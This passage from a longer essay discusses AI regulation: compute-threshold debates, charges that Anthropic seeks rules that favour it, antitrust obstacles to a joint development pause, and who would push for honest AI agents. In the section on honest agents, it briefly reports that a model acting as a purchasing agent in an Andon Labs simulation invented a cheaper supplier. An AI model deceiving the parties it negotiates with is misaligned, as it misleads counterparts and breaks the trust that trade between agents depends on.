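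The size of the burden depends on which companies the law covers. Sacks objected to a cutoff of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the calculations used to train a model, and put leading models at about 100 times that level (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). In October, he had warned that a draft bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover startups far below the frontier (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). A fixed cutoff does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If a training run of that size cost $10 million today and the price halved every two years, it would cost $1.25 million in six years.

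In a post archived by The Code, Anthropic replied that it tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. It cited California's SB 53, an AI safety law it supported, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Under such an exemption, the small developer in the example would pay nothing instead of 25% of its revenue. But according to an article in Lawfare, startups say these exemptions don't spare them the burden of compliance.

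An exemption for small companies also doesn't rebut the charge that Anthropic wants an advantage over its large rivals. Dave Karpf makes this charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), though he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. He says Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. If Anthropic has already paid for them, a law that makes everyone else pay improves its position. A limit on the pace of progress could also help whichever company is ahead, because its rivals would have less chance to overtake it.

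But the proposals would hurt Anthropic too. A longer wait before using new models for research hurts most the companies whose models already speed up their research, and Anthropic says its own do. So the rule could both protect Anthropic's lead and slow its work, and it is unclear which effect would be larger. A company may even be both Yandle's bootlegger and his Baptist, if it sincerely fears the technology and also expects the rule to help its business.

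Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators could stay independent. If an AI company pays them as well as its own staff, they depend on its money, and if it pays them much less, many will eventually want jobs there. Karpf notes that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a model work only because the government requires them. This is a good objection to a voluntary scheme, but Amodei asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory. A law could also let a regulator choose the evaluators and charge the companies for them.

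Smaller developers have objected to the process as well as the cost. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the rules too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, agrees that AI needs regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to decide what it should be.

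The strongest evidence that Anthropic wanted special treatment comes from its draft bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. For a company facing strict state rules, a weaker federal law that replaces them is a kind of exemption. In his November essay, Amodei instead called for a federal law that would mostly leave states free to go further. That position removes much of the advantage, if Anthropic keeps to it once Congress starts negotiating.

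In September, Sacks also objected that companies could slow down without the government's permission if they thought they should (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He was right about a company that slows down on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did. Altman also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But a company that slows down alone gets the payoff S. Mutual restraint depends on its rivals slowing down too, and the companies may need the government's permission to agree to that.

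### Why rivals can't simply agree

American antitrust law treats agreements between competitors with suspicion because competitors usually make them to raise prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most of them by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. Some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

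A joint pause would be an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products, so a court might see it as a limit on output. Felstead compares three versions of a scheme in which developers pause if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, but high if the companies sign a pact. The scheme is easier to defend if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who orders the pauses, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

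This is a serious problem for an assurance contract among AI developers. Such a contract needs firm commitments, a way to check them and a penalty for cheating, and all of these would help a prosecutor prove that the developers had made an agreement. If the developers left these features out to reduce the legal risk, they would have only unenforced pledges like the September accord.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI developers could reply that the danger in their case is far larger and falls mostly on people who are not their customers. But testing that argument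 in court might take years, and a company that loses an antitrust suit can owe three times the damage it caused.

In *Pennington*, the Supreme Court held that competitors do not break antitrust law by jointly asking the government for a rule, even if they hope it will ruin their rivals. Developers may therefore jointly ask Congress for a pause that they could not safely agree on among themselves. This gives companies that want assurance a good reason to seek a law, but it equally protects companies that want to raise their rivals' costs.

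Lawyers have proposed several ways to make cooperation on safety easier:

- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could publish guidance on when they would judge a joint pause by the rule of reason.
- Congress could create a safe harbour for specified kinds of cooperation, perhaps modelled on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks, as an article in Lawfare suggests.
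- Congress could require developers to stop when a model passes a set threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors.

The first option would leave some legal risk, because private parties and state attorneys general could still sue. A safe harbour would remove more of that risk but could also shelter ordinary collusion, which is close to what Gomez fears. Felstead (2025) argued in an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that fear of antitrust law may also deter developers from running joint safety tests and sharing information. An exemption limited to these activities would carry less risk of collusion than permission to coordinate the timing of product releases.

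By early December, Congress had passed none of the laws that the developers wanted.

### Who asks for honest agents?

The developers' requests mostly concern tests for catastrophic risks and the pace of development, not how agents treat their counterparts. A test for loss of control might catch an agent that breaks into another company's computers, but it wouldn't check whether a purchasing agent invents a cheaper supplier. Claude Fable 5 invented one in Andon Labs' simulation, and its developer has asked for some of the strictest rules. A company could meet every requirement in Amodei's outline and still sell unrestrained agents to the machine-parts firms.

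Firms that deploy agents or run marketplaces have more direct experience of how agents bargain, but none appears to have publicly asked for a law that forbids all agents from deceiving their counterparts. Their best-known demands are about access and disclosure. During its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon said that agents that shop on other companies' websites should operate openly and respect a store's decision not to take part. In January 2026, some independent shops complained that Amazon's own shopping agent, Buy for Me, offered their products without first asking them. The shops could opt out, but Amazon had asked for more from Perplexity than it had given them, so it seems to have wanted to bind others more than to set a minimum standard for everyone.

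In July 2025, the National Retail Federation, a trade group for American retailers, sued to block a New York law that requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It argued that the law forced retailers to make a misleading statement, and a federal judge dismissed the case that October. If disclosure drives customers away, retailers may be in a deadlock like the two shops with undisclosed bots, and would oppose the rule even if it bound all their rivals. But we can't tell from the suit whether they would also oppose a rule against lying.

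Wholesalers that wanted honest agents could try to agree among themselves to use them. A promise not to invent other buyers does not limit output, so it would carry less legal risk than a joint pause. In *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999), the Supreme Court asked for a fuller analysis before condemning a dentists' group that had restricted advertising to prevent misleading claims. Each wholesaler could also refuse uncertified agents on its own, but an agreement to refuse them all would be riskier because a court might treat it as an illegal boycott.

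A marketplace can avoid this problem because it sets the terms for everyone who trades there. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has banned agents that place orders without human review unless eBay gives permission. eBay could make honesty a condition of that permission and suspend agents that lie, which would give buyers and sellers some assurance that each other's agents are honest, without a new law. But sellers who disliked the condition could move to another marketplace, so eBay might want its competitors to adopt the same rule first.
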